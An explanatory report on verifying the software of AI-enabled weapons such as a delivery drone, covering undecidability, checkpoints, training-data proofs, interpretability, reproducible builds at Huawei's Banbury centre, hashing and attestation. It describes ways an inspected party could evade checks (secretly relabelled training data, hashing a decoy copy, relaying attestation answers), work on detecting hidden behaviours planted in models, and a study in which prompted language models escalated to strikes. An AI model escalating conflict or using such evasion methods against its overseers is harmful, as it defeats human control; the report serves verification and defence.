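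Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, an updated ranking from the company that made the benchmark, shows how much false alarm rates vary between models. One model found 49 percent of the backdoors and wrongly flagged 17 percent of clean programs, while another found 46 percent with no false alarms. If ten of a thousand programs contained a forbidden function, either model would find about five of them at these rates, but the first would also wrongly flag about 168 others. The second model's clean record may not hold up, because the benchmark has only 33 tasks and few of them test for false alarms. Stronger models have appeared since, so these scores are probably well below what AI agents could manage at the end of 2026.

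### What no analyser can decide

Detection rates can improve, but a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 sets a permanent limit. It covers properties that depend only on what a program outputs for each input, or whether it answers at all, and not on how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine, in finite time and for every program, whether that program has it.

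The proof relies on Alan Turing's 1936 result on the halting problem, which showed that no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such an algorithm existed, someone could use it to write a program that reads another program's text, works out whether that program would stop when given its own text as input, and then does the opposite. Given its own text, this new program would stop if and only if it did not stop, which is a contradiction.

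Now suppose that somebody has built a perfect analyser for the property "opens the hook on at least one input".

1. A program that loops forever and does nothing lacks the property. A program that opens the hook immediately has it. Call the second one A.
2. Take any program M and any input x. Write a new program N that first runs M on x, with M's outputs disconnected, and then does whatever A does.
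3. If M stops on x, N goes on to open the hook. If M never stops, N never gets that far and behaves exactly like the endless loop.
4. The analyser's answer about N therefore also settles whether M stops on x. This would work for every M and every x, which Turing proved impossible, so the perfect analyser cannot exist.

The same steps work for any other property that the endless loop lacks. If the endless loop has the property, the steps work for its opposite.

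The theorem assumes unlimited memory, but a drone's computer has a finite amount, so in principle somebody could test every case. Berzins gives the number of cases as 2 to the power of *b*, where *b* is the number of bits in all the inputs and stored values. With only 64 bits, testing them all at a billion tests a second would take 585 years, and a single small camera image has millions of bits.

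The theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but it may still be possible to get an answer about the one program an inspector has to assess. Berzins concludes that any practical certification procedure must produce both false positives and false negatives, or fail to reach a conclusion in some cases. This is slightly too pessimistic, because an analyser can avoid one of the two kinds of error by rejecting every program it cannot prove safe. It will then reject some harmless programs, which their developers will have to rewrite in a form it can check.

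To use the checker that Ernst and colleagues built, a developer writes a policy, six lines on average, that lists which information may go where, for example from the microphone to the phone's storage. The developer also labels variables in the source code, with about six labels per hundred lines. The checker then either proves that no other flows can occur or issues warnings. The proof assumes that the operating system is sound, and a human auditor has to approve any exceptions. In the DARPA trials, red teams that had the checker's source code wrote 57 malicious apps to defeat it, and Ernst's team still detected 82 percent of them. Most of the apps they missed did harm without sending information anywhere improper.

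For a drone that must wait for a human order, the policy might allow only the operator's command to reach the hook. The delivery drone would fail this check because the camera influences the hook through the condition `if pad_clear`. In Ernst and colleagues' system, a person reviews conditions of this kind, which made up 27 percent of conditions in eleven test apps. The review took auditors about half an hour per thousand lines of code, including time spent on the policy.

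Large programs that weren't written to be checked are harder to verify. Kothari and colleagues ran a leading formal-proof tool on three versions of the Linux operating system, 37 million lines in all, to check that every piece of code that locks a shared resource later unlocks it. The tool proved this in 65.7 percent of 66,609 cases. In the rest, it crashed or ran out of time. An inspector could not treat those failures as evidence of cheating, but could reasonably ask the inspected state to simplify the code.

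### Purpose is not in the program

A perfect analyser, if one could exist, would still not show what the drone is for. It could list every combination of inputs that opens the hook, but the list would be the same for the company, the army unit and the private contractor. Rice's theorem covers only properties of a program's behaviour, so it does not apply to intent and use, which can differ between two programs that behave identically.

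Fraser illustrated the problem with a Sudoku game and a map app that both read the phone's location and use the network, which is suspicious for a game but necessary for a map. Ernst and colleagues classed a game as malicious because it uploaded the user's photos and its description did not mention the upload. The same code would have been acceptable in a photo-sharing app. In both cases the analysts compared the software's behaviour with a declared purpose that came from outside the code, and under an arms agreement the inspected state would write that declaration.

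Code may not reveal its programmer's intent, even when everyone can read it and agrees on what it does. Kothari and colleagues discuss an error that Apple corrected in 2014, in which a programmer had repeated the line `goto fail`. The extra line made the software skip a check on secure internet connections. The same text could have come from a copy-and-paste slip or from a deliberate act to help spies.

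### Asking what can reach the weapon

Under Mittelsteadt's inspection scheme, inspectors check whether a particular command can reach a particular function, instead of asking what the software is for. Mittelsteadt argues that they only need to see the subsystems relevant to the rule and whatever sends those subsystems instructions. Many experts had assumed that inspectors would need all of a weapon's software, because any part they did not see might hide an AI program that fires the weapon.

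The state opens those subsystems to inspectors as verification zones. The others, including any secret software, become quarantine zones. Inspectors assume that a quarantine zone contains AI, without looking inside. If an instruction that controls a weapon can come from a quarantine zone, they must treat the weapon as one that AI could control.

Mittelsteadt's example is a military drone that may use force only with a human in the loop. The subsystem that releases the weapon is a verification zone, while fuel management can stay in quarantine. The inspector checks that the release subsystem contains no AI and then traces its inputs. If the inputs come only from other open zones without AI, the drone complies. If any controlling input comes from quarantine, the inspector cannot confirm compliance.

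In a real drone the zones have to communicate, so Mittelsteadt adds verification checkpoints. A checkpoint is a small program at the border of a verification zone that authenticates each instruction and blocks any that the rules do not allow. It could be short enough for an inspector to read in full, which would also make it a good candidate for formal proof. A "centaur checkpoint" might accept target coordinates from a navigation AI but refuse an order to fire. States would have to decide whether a person who only confirms the AI's choice of target counts as a human in the loop.

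On the delivery drone, the hook and its controller would be the verification zone, and the computer with the object detector would be in quarantine. The checkpoint could accept an order to open the hook only from the operator, and let the detector do no more than block the order when somebody is standing on the pad. The order should expire within a second or two. If it stayed valid for an hour, the detector could block it until a truck of the right type drove into view, and would in effect determine the target.

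This arrangement would be expensive for the company because staff would have to confirm every delivery, even though the agreement does not prohibit automatic parcel delivery. Mittelsteadt accepts that few existing systems would fit the scheme because their subsystems are too interconnected to separate easily. States would therefore have to introduce zones gradually as they built new systems. He compares this with the destruction of American chemical weapons, which took decades. Sending every instruction through one point may also slow the machine down. Opening part of the code makes it easier to attack, since anyone who learns how the checkpoint works can look for flaws in it. States would also give up some secrecy, though Mittelsteadt expects them to keep their best technology out of the open zones and look for an advantage elsewhere.

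The operating system is a more serious difficulty. Mittelsteadt thinks states will refuse to show it and is willing to treat it as a black box. But the operating system controls which programs can write to which parts of memory, so if the checkpoint runs on the same processor, secret software could alter or bypass it. Berzins raises a similar problem with ordinary code. In many programming languages, any code that handles memory addresses might overwrite instructions elsewhere, and such code is spread throughout most systems, so analysts can't check only a few critical modules. A checkpoint that inspectors could trust would probably need its own processor and memory, with a single connection to the rest of the drone.

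With that separation, the inspector could read a few hundred lines and know that the hook opens only on an order carrying the operator's credentials. The object detector would stay in quarantine, and the drone would pass inspection whether the detector had learned to recognise landing pads or armoured vehicles.

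## Inspecting trained models and their training data

The object detector is stored in two files on the drone's computer. One is a program that multiplies and adds long lists of numbers in a fixed order. Developers often download such programs for free, and the same one can run a detector for ripe strawberries or for tanks. The other file contains the weights, a few million numbers in a small detector, which hold everything specific to the task. An inspector who reads the program learns how the drone does its arithmetic, but not what it detects. Printing out the weights would not show this either, because no single number stands for a tractor or a tank.

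Lueck (2019), in *Machine Learning-Powered Artificial Intelligence in Arms Control*, contrasts trained models with older software, in which programmers wrote "if-then" rules that another person could follow. A detector processes an image in layers. The first compares the brightness of pixels to find edges, the second looks for corners and contours among the edges, and the third identifies parts of objects, such as legs or a nose. The detector then outputs probabilities, for example 72 percent for a person, 19 percent for an animal and 9 percent for a car. Lueck concludes that a human cannot follow a decision through a model with thousands or millions of learned numbers. However, ordinary code, which an inspector can read, determines how the drone responds to those probabilities.

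### The four parts of an AI weapon

In 2022 Thomas Reinhold divided an AI weapon into four parts that arms control might address: the training data, the classifiers (the categories that developers train the model to recognise), the model, and the effector (the weapon that the model controls). The table applies his division to the delivery drone.

| Part | What the inspector can examine | Hard to explain on a civilian drone | Fits either purpose |
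|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Pictures, labels, contracts for collecting them | Thousands of labelled thermal images of tanks from above | People and trucks seen from above |
| Classifiers | The list of categories | "Combatant" | "Person" |
| Model | Size, structure, weights | Very little | Nearly everything |
| Effector | Hook, rack, wiring | A rack with a fitting for a bomb's safety wire | A plain hook |

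Labelled training data is probably the best of the four as evidence of design intent. SIPRI makes an exception for models trained on large unlabelled collections. Finding some pictures of tanks in the data also proves little. The thousand standard categories of ImageNet include tanks, warplanes, missiles and assault rifles, and developers often save time by starting from a model already trained on it. The model in a strawberry-picking robot may therefore have been trained on around a thousand pictures of tanks. An inspector should be more interested in how many such pictures the developers added themselves, and whether they show tanks as a drone would see them.

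A "combatant" category suggests a military purpose because combatant is a status under the laws of war, and somebody had to decide which people in the pictures had it. A parcel company has no reason to do that. It does need a "person" category, so that its drones don't drop parcels on people, but an attacker may need nothing more specific. Many categories fall between these two. "Person with a rifle", for example, could help an attacker find targets or help wardens find poachers in a game reserve.

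The list of categories is also easy to falsify. The detector produces only a number, such as category 3, and a short text file matches the number to a name. A state could write "tractor" next to the number for tanks without changing the model's weights. The inspector can count the categories from the shape of the model's last layer, and so would notice an extra one. But to confirm that category 3 means tractors, the inspector has to run the model on pictures.

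A model's weights and structure are evidence of what it can do, but of little else. The effector, the device that the model's output triggers, shows what a detection can lead to, since the same detector could trigger a camera shutter or a bomb release. An inspector who finds both the category "person" in the model and a bomb rack on the drone therefore learns more than from either finding alone.

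### Training the model again

Reinhold also proposed a way to check the declared training data. The inspector trains a clean model on that data and gives the same inputs to the clean model and the fielded one. If their outputs differ, the fielded model may have learned from data the state did not declare.

Repeating the whole training run is affordable for the drone's small detector, but not for the largest models. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, point out that a government that did this routinely would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined.

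The outputs will never match exactly. Training starts from random weights and takes the pictures in a random order, and the inspector can reproduce both if the developers kept a record. But a graphics processor adds many numbers in parallel and rounds the results, so a different order of addition can change the last digits, and these tiny differences grow over thousands of steps. Choi and colleagues describe this hardware noise as irreducible, and no two runs end with exactly the same weights. The inspector therefore needs a tolerance, and could set one by training several clean models and measuring how often they disagree with one another. If they disagree on two pictures in a hundred, the inspector cannot object when the fielded model disagrees with them at the same rate.

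A hidden skill can stay within that tolerance because it appears only on certain pictures. Suppose the company secretly added 500 pictures of tanks to the training data and labelled them "tractor". The clean model and the fielded one might agree almost perfectly on ten thousand pictures of farms and gardens. On a picture of a tank, however, the clean model might give "tractor" a probability of 30 percent and the fielded one 98 percent. According to *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, a 2020 paper on deliberately corrupted training data, tests after training are highly unlikely to reveal such effects because there are so many possible inputs. An arms inspector has a somewhat better chance, since tanks are an obvious thing to test.

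If the company retrains its detector every month on pictures from recent flights, the fielded model soon stops matching the data the state declared in spring. The state would have to declare each new batch, and the inspector would have to repeat the check. Somebody could also train the approved model further after the inspector leaves. Training an existing detector to recognize one more kind of vehicle may take only a few hundred pictures and an hour or two on a desktop computer.

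A perfect match confirms only that the declaration was complete. If the declared data includes people and trucks seen from above, the drone can find them and still pass the check.

### Proving which data went in

The 2020 paper had already suggested a less demanding approach based on hashes, short codes that change if a file changes. The developer records hashes of the training data, so that nobody can later substitute different data undetected, and a checker repeats selected parts of the training. This guarantees that the developer used the data provided, but it does not show whether that data serves a military purpose.

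Choi and colleagues posed a more demanding version of this check, which they called "Proof-of-Training-Data". The developer gives the inspector the data, the code and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. The inspection then has three main parts.

1. The developer must derive the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the whole data set. Changing one bit of the data produces a completely different order, which makes it very hard to start from finished weights and invent an innocent data set that would have led to them.
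2. For a short time after training on something, a model does unusually well on it. The inspector tests whether each checkpoint shows this effect for the data that supposedly came just before it.
3. The inspector looks for suspiciously large changes in the weights between checkpoints and repeats the training for those segments.

For the first two elements, the inspector needs about 1.3 percent of the computing used in the original training. Choi and colleagues tried their method on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights. In one experiment they secretly added data to a single segment, either 50 percent more of the same kind of text or 5 percent from a different source. The memory test missed both additions, because an inspector cannot test a model on undisclosed data. But the change in the weights was unusually large, and repeating the segment confirmed that something was wrong.

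Secretly adding training data is the form of cheating that matters most to an arms inspector, and the method is weakest against small additions. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that it would not detect a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, and 500 tank pictures would fit that description. They warn that the memory test may need adjusting for image models such as the drone's detector, which train on a smaller data set many times over. The inspector would also see all the data, code and weights, which few armies would accept.

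Cryptographers are working on the secrecy problem with zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that a particular model produced a particular output, proofs that every training step used the declared data and weights, and proofs of some narrower property of the training. Inspectors would most want a proof of every training step, but producing one takes an enormous amount of computation. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a proving time of about 15 minutes per training step for VGG-11, an image-recognition network from 2014. At that rate, proving a run of 10,000 steps would take about 104 days.

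Their own system avoids this burden by leaving the training out of the proof. The developer first commits to one set of weights by sending a code that matches no other set. The auditor then chooses the test material, and the developer proves what score the committed model achieves on it. In a prototype covering the main operations of a language model, proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. If somebody adapted the method to object detectors, an inspector could learn how well a secret model recognises armoured vehicles, and the state could not switch to a worse model after seeing the test pictures. The result would measure the model's capability but would not show which data the developers had used to train it.

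*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, describes ZkAudit, a system that comes closer to inspecting the data. The developer commits to the data set and the weights and proves that training on that data produced those weights. Auditors can later ask for calculations on the data and weights without seeing either. An inspector would do better to have an agreed detector count the tanks in the hidden pictures than to ask how many pictures are labelled "tank", because a state that had relabelled its tanks as tractors could truthfully answer "none".

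Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, reduce the work of verification in a different way, by recording the training as it happens. Their software writes a signed entry for each step, with a fingerprint of the weights and a hash of the data, and replays a random sample of the steps. They tested it on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. By checking 1 percent of the steps, it almost always detected data that had been added, removed or substituted, provided the amount was large enough to poison a model. Training the largest model took at most 19 percent longer. An inspector can also check whether the developer used a particular piece of data. But the inspector needs the exact data to find a match, so a state could avoid matching an inspector's collection of tank pictures by photographing its own tanks.

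The record is also only as trustworthy as the program that signs it. In the fast version, this program runs on the developer's computers, scrambled to prevent the developer from altering or imitating it. Liu and Sharma call this protection an engineering assumption. It may be reasonable for their intended users, researchers who want others to believe their published results, but an intelligence service would have far more time and skill to unscramble the program. The record must also begin with the first training step, so models that already exist when states sign an agreement would have none.

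### Looking inside the model

If an inspector could tell from a model's weights what it can do, its training history would matter much less. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour by what happens inside it. For arms control, the ideal result would be a complete list of everything a detector can recognise, so that an inspector could confirm that tanks are not on it.

Researchers are not close to producing such a list, and some of the best-known teams have stopped making it their main goal. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic used to focus on fully understanding models by breaking them down into interpretable components, but now gives priority to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing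 it down, which makes it harder to catch problems by reading what they write. The team now uses tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and some of its monitors depend on them, but it does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

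Those tools are better at finding something in a model than at showing that it is absent. One tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words the activity in a middle layer makes the model more likely to produce, which gives a rough list of the concepts the model is using at that moment. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report a version that discards some of the noisiest measurements and more reliably picks up intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. They ask readers to treat the result like preliminary work from a lab meeting. If the word "tank" appeared while a supposed farming model processed an image of a field, an inspector would have good reason to ask why. The word's absence would not show that the model can't recognise tanks, because there might not have been one in the image.

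Comparing two models looks more promising. Few developers train a model from scratch, and a state could declare which public model it started from. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compare each neuron, a small calculating unit inside a language model, with the same neuron before additional training. Researchers had planted hidden behaviours in the models, and the comparison helped an auditor find those behaviours from the weights. An inspector could likewise compare the drone's detector with the public model it was built from, looking for neurons that had changed and then for the pictures that activate them. It is still unclear whether this works on image models, or against a state that expects the comparison.

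Shone and Dunlap also tested "unlearning", which developers use to try to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model. In models that were supposed to have forgotten material useful for cyberattacks, most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. An inspector should therefore be sceptical if a state says it has deleted a military skill from a model, because the state may be able to restore the skill with much less effort than it would take to teach it from scratch.

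Fujimoto and Benz, who work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre, do not think interpretability yet gives conclusive evidence. They seem right about cases where an inspector has to prove a violation to a hostile government. Anthropic's researchers are cautious too, even though they have full access to their models and nobody is trying to deceive them with the weights. But an inspector could use weaker evidence to decide which documents to request or which pictures to test, and comparing neurons may already be good enough to try for that.

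### When the prompt decides the use

A general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, can write a letter, translate a manual or describe a photograph. Users give it a task in a prompt, which is an instruction in ordinary language. The program around the model controls what information it receives and what actions its answers can trigger.

Fujimoto and Benz describe an experiment by Rivera and colleagues (2024) that shows how little it takes to give such a model a military role. Rivera's team prompted five off-the-shelf language models, including GPT-4 and Llama-2-Chat, to act as military or foreign-policy decision-makers for imaginary countries. The models could choose among actions that ranged from trade negotiations to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes, and all five tended to escalate. This matters for inspection because the researchers needed no new training data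 and used the same weights that other people were using to write emails.

Defence companies can also use existing commercial models. Help Net Security lists partnerships between Anduril and OpenAI, Palantir and Microsoft, and Lockheed Martin and Meta. If a contractor trained its partner's model further on military data, that data would be evidence of military intent, but if it used the model unchanged, an inspector would find only a commercial product.

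Reinhold's division is much less useful here. The training data includes much of the public internet, with its army manuals and war histories, so almost any topic will be in it. The model has no fixed list of categories, because the user names them in the prompt. The model file is the same whether a hospital or an artillery unit uses it. An inspector is left with the effector and two things that Reinhold's four parts do not separately cover: the prompt and the surrounding program. The inspector can read both, and might learn a lot from a program that sends the model drone video and passes its answers to a weapon. The logs would also help, if the state kept them and agreed to share them.

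The delivery drone could move into this class without any change to its hardware. Some object detectors already accept their categories as text, so the company could replace its own model with a public one and write "landing pad" in a configuration file. Even if every proof about the training data were sound and every weight matched the public version, the operator could make the drone look for armoured vehicles by replacing those two words in the file or sending new ones by radio after take-off.

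## Confirming that the inspected code is the code that runs

An inspector who reads the drone's source code and tests its object detector learns about one version of the software on one day. The company can send a new version to every drone by radio overnight, and a mechanic can swap a memory card in less than a minute. The state may also have handed over source code that nobody used to build the drone's software.

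To rule this out, the inspector has to show that the source code produced a particular binary, that this binary is on the drone, and that it stays there. These steps make the earlier findings apply to the drone that flies, but they don't show what the software is for.

### From source code to binary

An inspector can compile the source code and compare the result with the state's binary, but with ordinary tools the two files will usually differ even if nobody has cheated. Compilers and packaging tools often write the date or the source folder's name into the binary. They may also process files in whatever order the disk lists them, and a newer version of the compiler may arrange the same instructions differently. An inspector who finds ten thousand differing bytes can't easily tell whether any of them matter.

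A reproducible build removes these causes. The developers fix the version of every tool and library, replace the date with an agreed value, put the files in a set order and write down the whole recipe. Anyone who follows it should get a bit-for-bit identical file. Volunteers have done this for most of the packages in Debian, a free operating system, so the method works on large, varied collections of software. If the inspector and the state compile the drone's code on separate computers and get identical files, the source code the inspector saw is the code that produced the state's file. Nobody can repeat a training run exactly, so the recipe has to include the object detector's weights as a finished file.

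The inspector must also trust the compiler. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, showed in 1984 that a doctored compiler can add a backdoor that does not appear in any source code.

### Britain's inspection of Huawei

The British government has probably spent longer than any other trying to match a foreign company's source code to its binaries. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 to examine equipment that British phone and broadband operators use from Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer. Huawei owned the centre, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) directed its work. According to Verdict, Oliver Dowden, the minister then responsible, said the centre was legally part of Huawei to protect the company's intellectual property, although the intelligence agency GCHQ vetted the staff.

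The UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013) records that Parliament's intelligence committee doubted that this arrangement made the centre independent enough. The committee recommended that the centre's staff should be GCHQ employees, or at least that the government should strengthen its oversight of the centre. An Oversight Board followed in 2014, chaired by the head of the government's cyber security work, with a senior Huawei executive as deputy chair. The board commissioned a yearly audit of the centre's independence.

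The centre had more access than an arms inspector could expect. Huawei approved the centre's new building to hold all of the company's source code. At the end of 2018 the centre had 38 staff, who needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. They completed evaluations of 39 products that year. But according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019*, nobody could be confident that the source code they examined was precisely the code used to build the binaries in British networks.

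Huawei had supplied four products for a trial of "binary equivalence", in which the centre would compile each one from source and compare the result with Huawei's own version, allowing for differences that did not matter. One product, which connects home broadband lines to the network, had a repeatable build by 2018. British operators could not install that version because it depended on other software versions that their networks did not have. The centre had not finished checking any of the other three by the end of the year.

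The cause was the way Huawei built its software. The computers that compiled it still held source code and other material left over from earlier builds. Some of the build tools could produce different output from the same input, and some changed their output depending on the computer's settings. Components with apparently identical version numbers differed significantly. The centre had described many of these faults in 2016, and Huawei had rejected the findings.

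The NCSC blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not think Chinese state interference had caused them. Careless engineering can prevent an arms inspector from matching the inspected code to the running code, just as deliberate substitution can, so a state that had substituted code could blame its engineers. An agreement should therefore require a reproducible build from the start, so that a state that cannot provide one has failed to meet an obligation, whatever the reason.

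The results then improved. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020) states that the centre had verified binary equivalence for eight product builds, which gave confidence that it had inspected those specific products. Huawei was still treating each match as a special project, not a normal result of its build process, and the NCSC doubted that this approach would last. The number of versions also added to the centre's work, because in 2019 Britain's four operators were using five versions of Huawei's 5G base station and the centre had to analyse each one.

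*Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* again reports eight builds, for 2020, and calls this progress in line with expectations. It also repeats Huawei's promise to provide binary equivalence for all officially released network products it sold in Britain from December 2020. The public could not easily check whether the company kept this promise. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* reported that no HCSEC report had appeared since 2021, and cited the Telegraph's claim that Nadine Dorries, then culture secretary, had decided against publication.

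By then, American sanctions had done more than any finding in Banbury to change British policy. In May 2019 the United States restricted trade with Huawei, including its British subsidiary, which delayed some of the centre's purchases of testing tools. Huawei also began to replace American components, so the centre had to examine new hardware. After further American restrictions in 2020, the NCSC feared that it could no longer give enough assurance about some products and advised operators to stop buying them. The government announced that operators would have to remove Huawei equipment from Britain's 5G networks by 2027. The centre moved into a separate company, still indirectly owned by Huawei, to escape the sanctions.

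The government has since replaced the oversight committee with "stronger departmental governance arrangements", according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*. In August 2026 it sought powers to order companies in sectors such as energy, water and health to stop using a supplier's products, possibly without publicly naming the supplier (Martin, 2026, *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*). Britain seems to have moved from inspecting risky suppliers towards excluding them.

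An arms inspector would be in a weaker position than the staff in Banbury. The equipment the staff examined ran in British networks, while an army keeps its drones on its own bases. Huawei also cooperated for years because it wanted to keep its customers, and an army would not lose sales by refusing to cooperate.

### From the binary to the drone

Once the inspector has an approved binary, they need to check that the drone carries it. A hash lets them do this without keeping a copy of the code. Mittelsteadt gives the example of SHA-256, a widely used hash function, which turns the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis into a string of 64 characters. The same input always gives the same hash, and the calculation is quick. Nobody should be able to work back from the hash to the input, or find two inputs with the same hash, in a reasonable time. Even the smallest change to the input gives a completely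 different hash.

Suppose the drone has a settings file that contains a single character, 1 if the hook must wait for a human order and 0 if it need not. Computers store these two characters as patterns of eight bits that differ only in the last bit. Their SHA-256 hashes are:

| Content of the file | Hash |
|---|---|
| 1 | `6b86b273ff34fce19d6b804eff5a3f5747ada4eaa22f1d49c01e52ddb7875b4b` |
| 0 | `5feceb66ffc86f38d952786c6d696c79c2dbc239dd4e91b46729d73a27fb57e9` |

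The two hashes match in only four of their 64 positions. Each position can hold any of 16 characters, so two unrelated hashes would also match in about four. An inspector who had recorded the first hash would see that the file had changed. The inspector could not tell from the hash what had changed, and correcting a spelling mistake in a longer file would change its hash just as much.

The example also shows that a hash hides a file's content only if nobody can guess that content. Anyone can calculate both hashes in the table and so find out which setting a drone has. The usual remedy for short files is to add a long random number before hashing.

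Some settings, such as the delivery address, change on every flight, so a hash of the drone's entire memory would never match the record. But if the inspector leaves the whole settings file out of the hash, the operator can use that file to change the rule for the hook, or to replace "landing pad" with "armoured vehicle" in a detector that accepts its categories as text. The agreement would therefore need a short list of values that may vary, which could include the address. The inspector would still hash the rule for the hook and the detector's categories, and would have to read the fixed code to make sure that it accepts nothing from outside except the listed values.

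Legitimate updates cause a similar difficulty. If the company fixes a fault every two weeks, the approved hash goes out of date 26 times a year. Reproducible builds let the inspector compare the new source code with the old, read the changed lines and compile the result. A changed line can affect code far from it, so this saves less work than it seems to. Refusing all updates between inspections would be simpler, but it would leave known security holes in every drone.

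Mittelsteadt acknowledges that hash functions can fail, and that even some endorsed by the American standards agency have had serious weaknesses. A state could then alter its code and still produce the expected hash. He considers this immensely improbable for the best functions, and points out that anyone who broke the one behind Bitcoin could have made a fortune. But the inspected state can try a far easier attack than the one he describes, because it writes both the innocent program and the forbidden one and can adjust both until their hashes match. With SHA-256, this would take about 2 to the power of 128 attempts, which is still out of reach, compared with about 2 to the power of 256 to match a file it cannot change. In 2017, researchers carried out the easier attack on SHA-1, an older function, by producing two different documents with the same hash. Recording hashes from two unrelated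 functions would be a simple precaution.

A more practical way to cheat is to hash the wrong file. If the inspector asks the drone's own computer for the hash, its software can hash a stored copy of the approved binary while running something else. The inspector should therefore remove the memory chip or card and read it with separate equipment. Where that is impossible, computer scientists have proposed filling all the unused memory with random numbers. If the approved software takes up 8 gigabytes of a 32-gigabyte memory, the inspector loads 24 gigabytes of random numbers and asks for a hash of the entire memory. A drone that also stored a forbidden program would have had to delete some of the numbers, and could not calculate the right hash. This works only if the inspector knows how much memory the drone has, and a second memory chip hidden under another component would defeat it.

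In a large fleet, inspectors would check a sample rather than every drone. If one drone in twenty carried altered code, a random sample of 60 would include at least one altered drone about 95 percent of the time. The inspector has to choose the drones, and the state must not have time to reload the approved software before the check.

### After the inspector leaves

The inspector can return and hash the software again, but a state that knows the date of the visit can restore the approved version beforehand. Mittelsteadt suggests fitting the machine with a device that hashes its code from time to time and broadcasts the result. He describes the device as theoretical and the idea as somewhat invasive. An army would object to a drone that transmitted during an operation, since the signal could reveal its position. The device could store its results until the drone landed, but the inspector would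 then learn of a change only after the flight. The device would also need its own connection to the memory, because the drone's computer could report a false hash.

Weapons makers already use anti-tamper methods to protect software. Mittelsteadt reports that the US Defense Department aims to make tampering so slow and expensive that a new generation of the technology will be in use before an attacker succeeds. One method, an encryption wrapper, keeps the code encrypted except while the system is using it. Another, obfuscation, scrambles a program so that people cannot understand it but computers can still run it. An inspector could keep a copy of the scrambled program and compare it with the drone's software on the next visit. However, DARPA estimated that undoing the best existing obfuscation took only about a day's work. A scrambled program also reveals more than a hash, because anyone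 who has it can run it and see what it does.

Anti-tamper methods were meant to protect a weapon from an enemy who captures it. Under an arms agreement, the suspect is the owner, who may have designed the protection and can practise defeating it on as many copies as it likes. Mittelsteadt expects these methods to deter and detect changes, but not to prevent them. He also proposes watching for changes from outside by monitoring the electromagnetic signals a computer gives off while it works.

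Attestation uses a chip inside the machine to report on the machine's software. Nvidia's data-centre AI chips have offered it since the H100, a model announced in 2022, so that a customer who rents a distant computer can check what it is running. In outline it works like this:

1. When the machine starts, a small program that nobody can alter hashes the next program before running it. That program hashes the one after it, and so on.
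2. The chip keeps these hashes where later software can add to them but cannot erase them.
3. The inspector sends the chip a fresh random number, which stops the state from replaying an old answer.
4. The chip signs the random number and the hashes with a secret key that its manufacturer placed inside it.
5. The inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's public records and compares the hashes with the approved ones.

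Both sides then have to trust the manufacturer. An American inspector might accept Nvidia's signature, but a Chinese inspector would have reason to wonder whether Nvidia, or an American agency, could sign false statements. The roles would be reversed for a chip made by Huawei.

Even a genuine signature covers only what the chip hashed, usually when it loaded the software. It does not cover a prompt or delivery address that arrives later, or the software on a second computer in the same drone. A compromised machine can also pass the inspector's random number to an approved machine elsewhere and return that machine's answer, unless the inspector has tied the chip's key to a particular drone. In 2025 and 2026, researchers continued to find ways around the protections that attestation depends on, some of which required physical access to the machine. Cloud customers can often tolerate the risk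 of physical attacks because data centres have guards, but an inspected state controls both the machine and its guards.

### Equipment that both sides have to trust

No army will let a foreign inspector plug an unknown device into its drone, because the device could copy secret files or plant a virus. But if the army supplies the device, it could build one that shows the approved hash every time. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem with the computers that measure warheads. Radiation from a container can confirm that there is a warhead inside, but the full measurement would also reveal details of the weapon's design. The proposed solution is an information barrier, a computer that analyses the measurement without displaying it and shows only a pass or a fail.

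The host country and the inspector need different assurances about that computer, which nuclear specialists name separately. *Strengthening Software Authentication with the ROSE Software Suite* (White, 2006) uses "certification" for the host country's check that the system protects the host's secrets, and "authentication" for the inspector's check that the system does what it should, and nothing else, for as long as the agreement lasts. Both sides have to understand all the hardware and software, and a change that reassures one side can make the other trust the system less. For example, White rules out letting the inspector add monitoring code, because the host could then no longer trust the program.

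White, who worked at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, recommended keeping the system as simple as possible. The inspector would have to authenticate the operating system as well as the measuring program and, to a lesser extent, the tools that compiled them. White compared MS-DOS, an old operating system that ran from a single 1.44-megabyte floppy disk, with a test version of Windows Vista that needed 15 gigabytes of free disk space, about ten thousand times as much.

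Testing is not enough to find hidden rules in a program. White imagines a program with the hidden rule "Every Friday, pass the third container measured". An inspector could test it all week with every kind of container and still miss the rule, because it depends on the clock. Somebody has to find every line that reads the time and trace what it affects, which requires software when the program is long.

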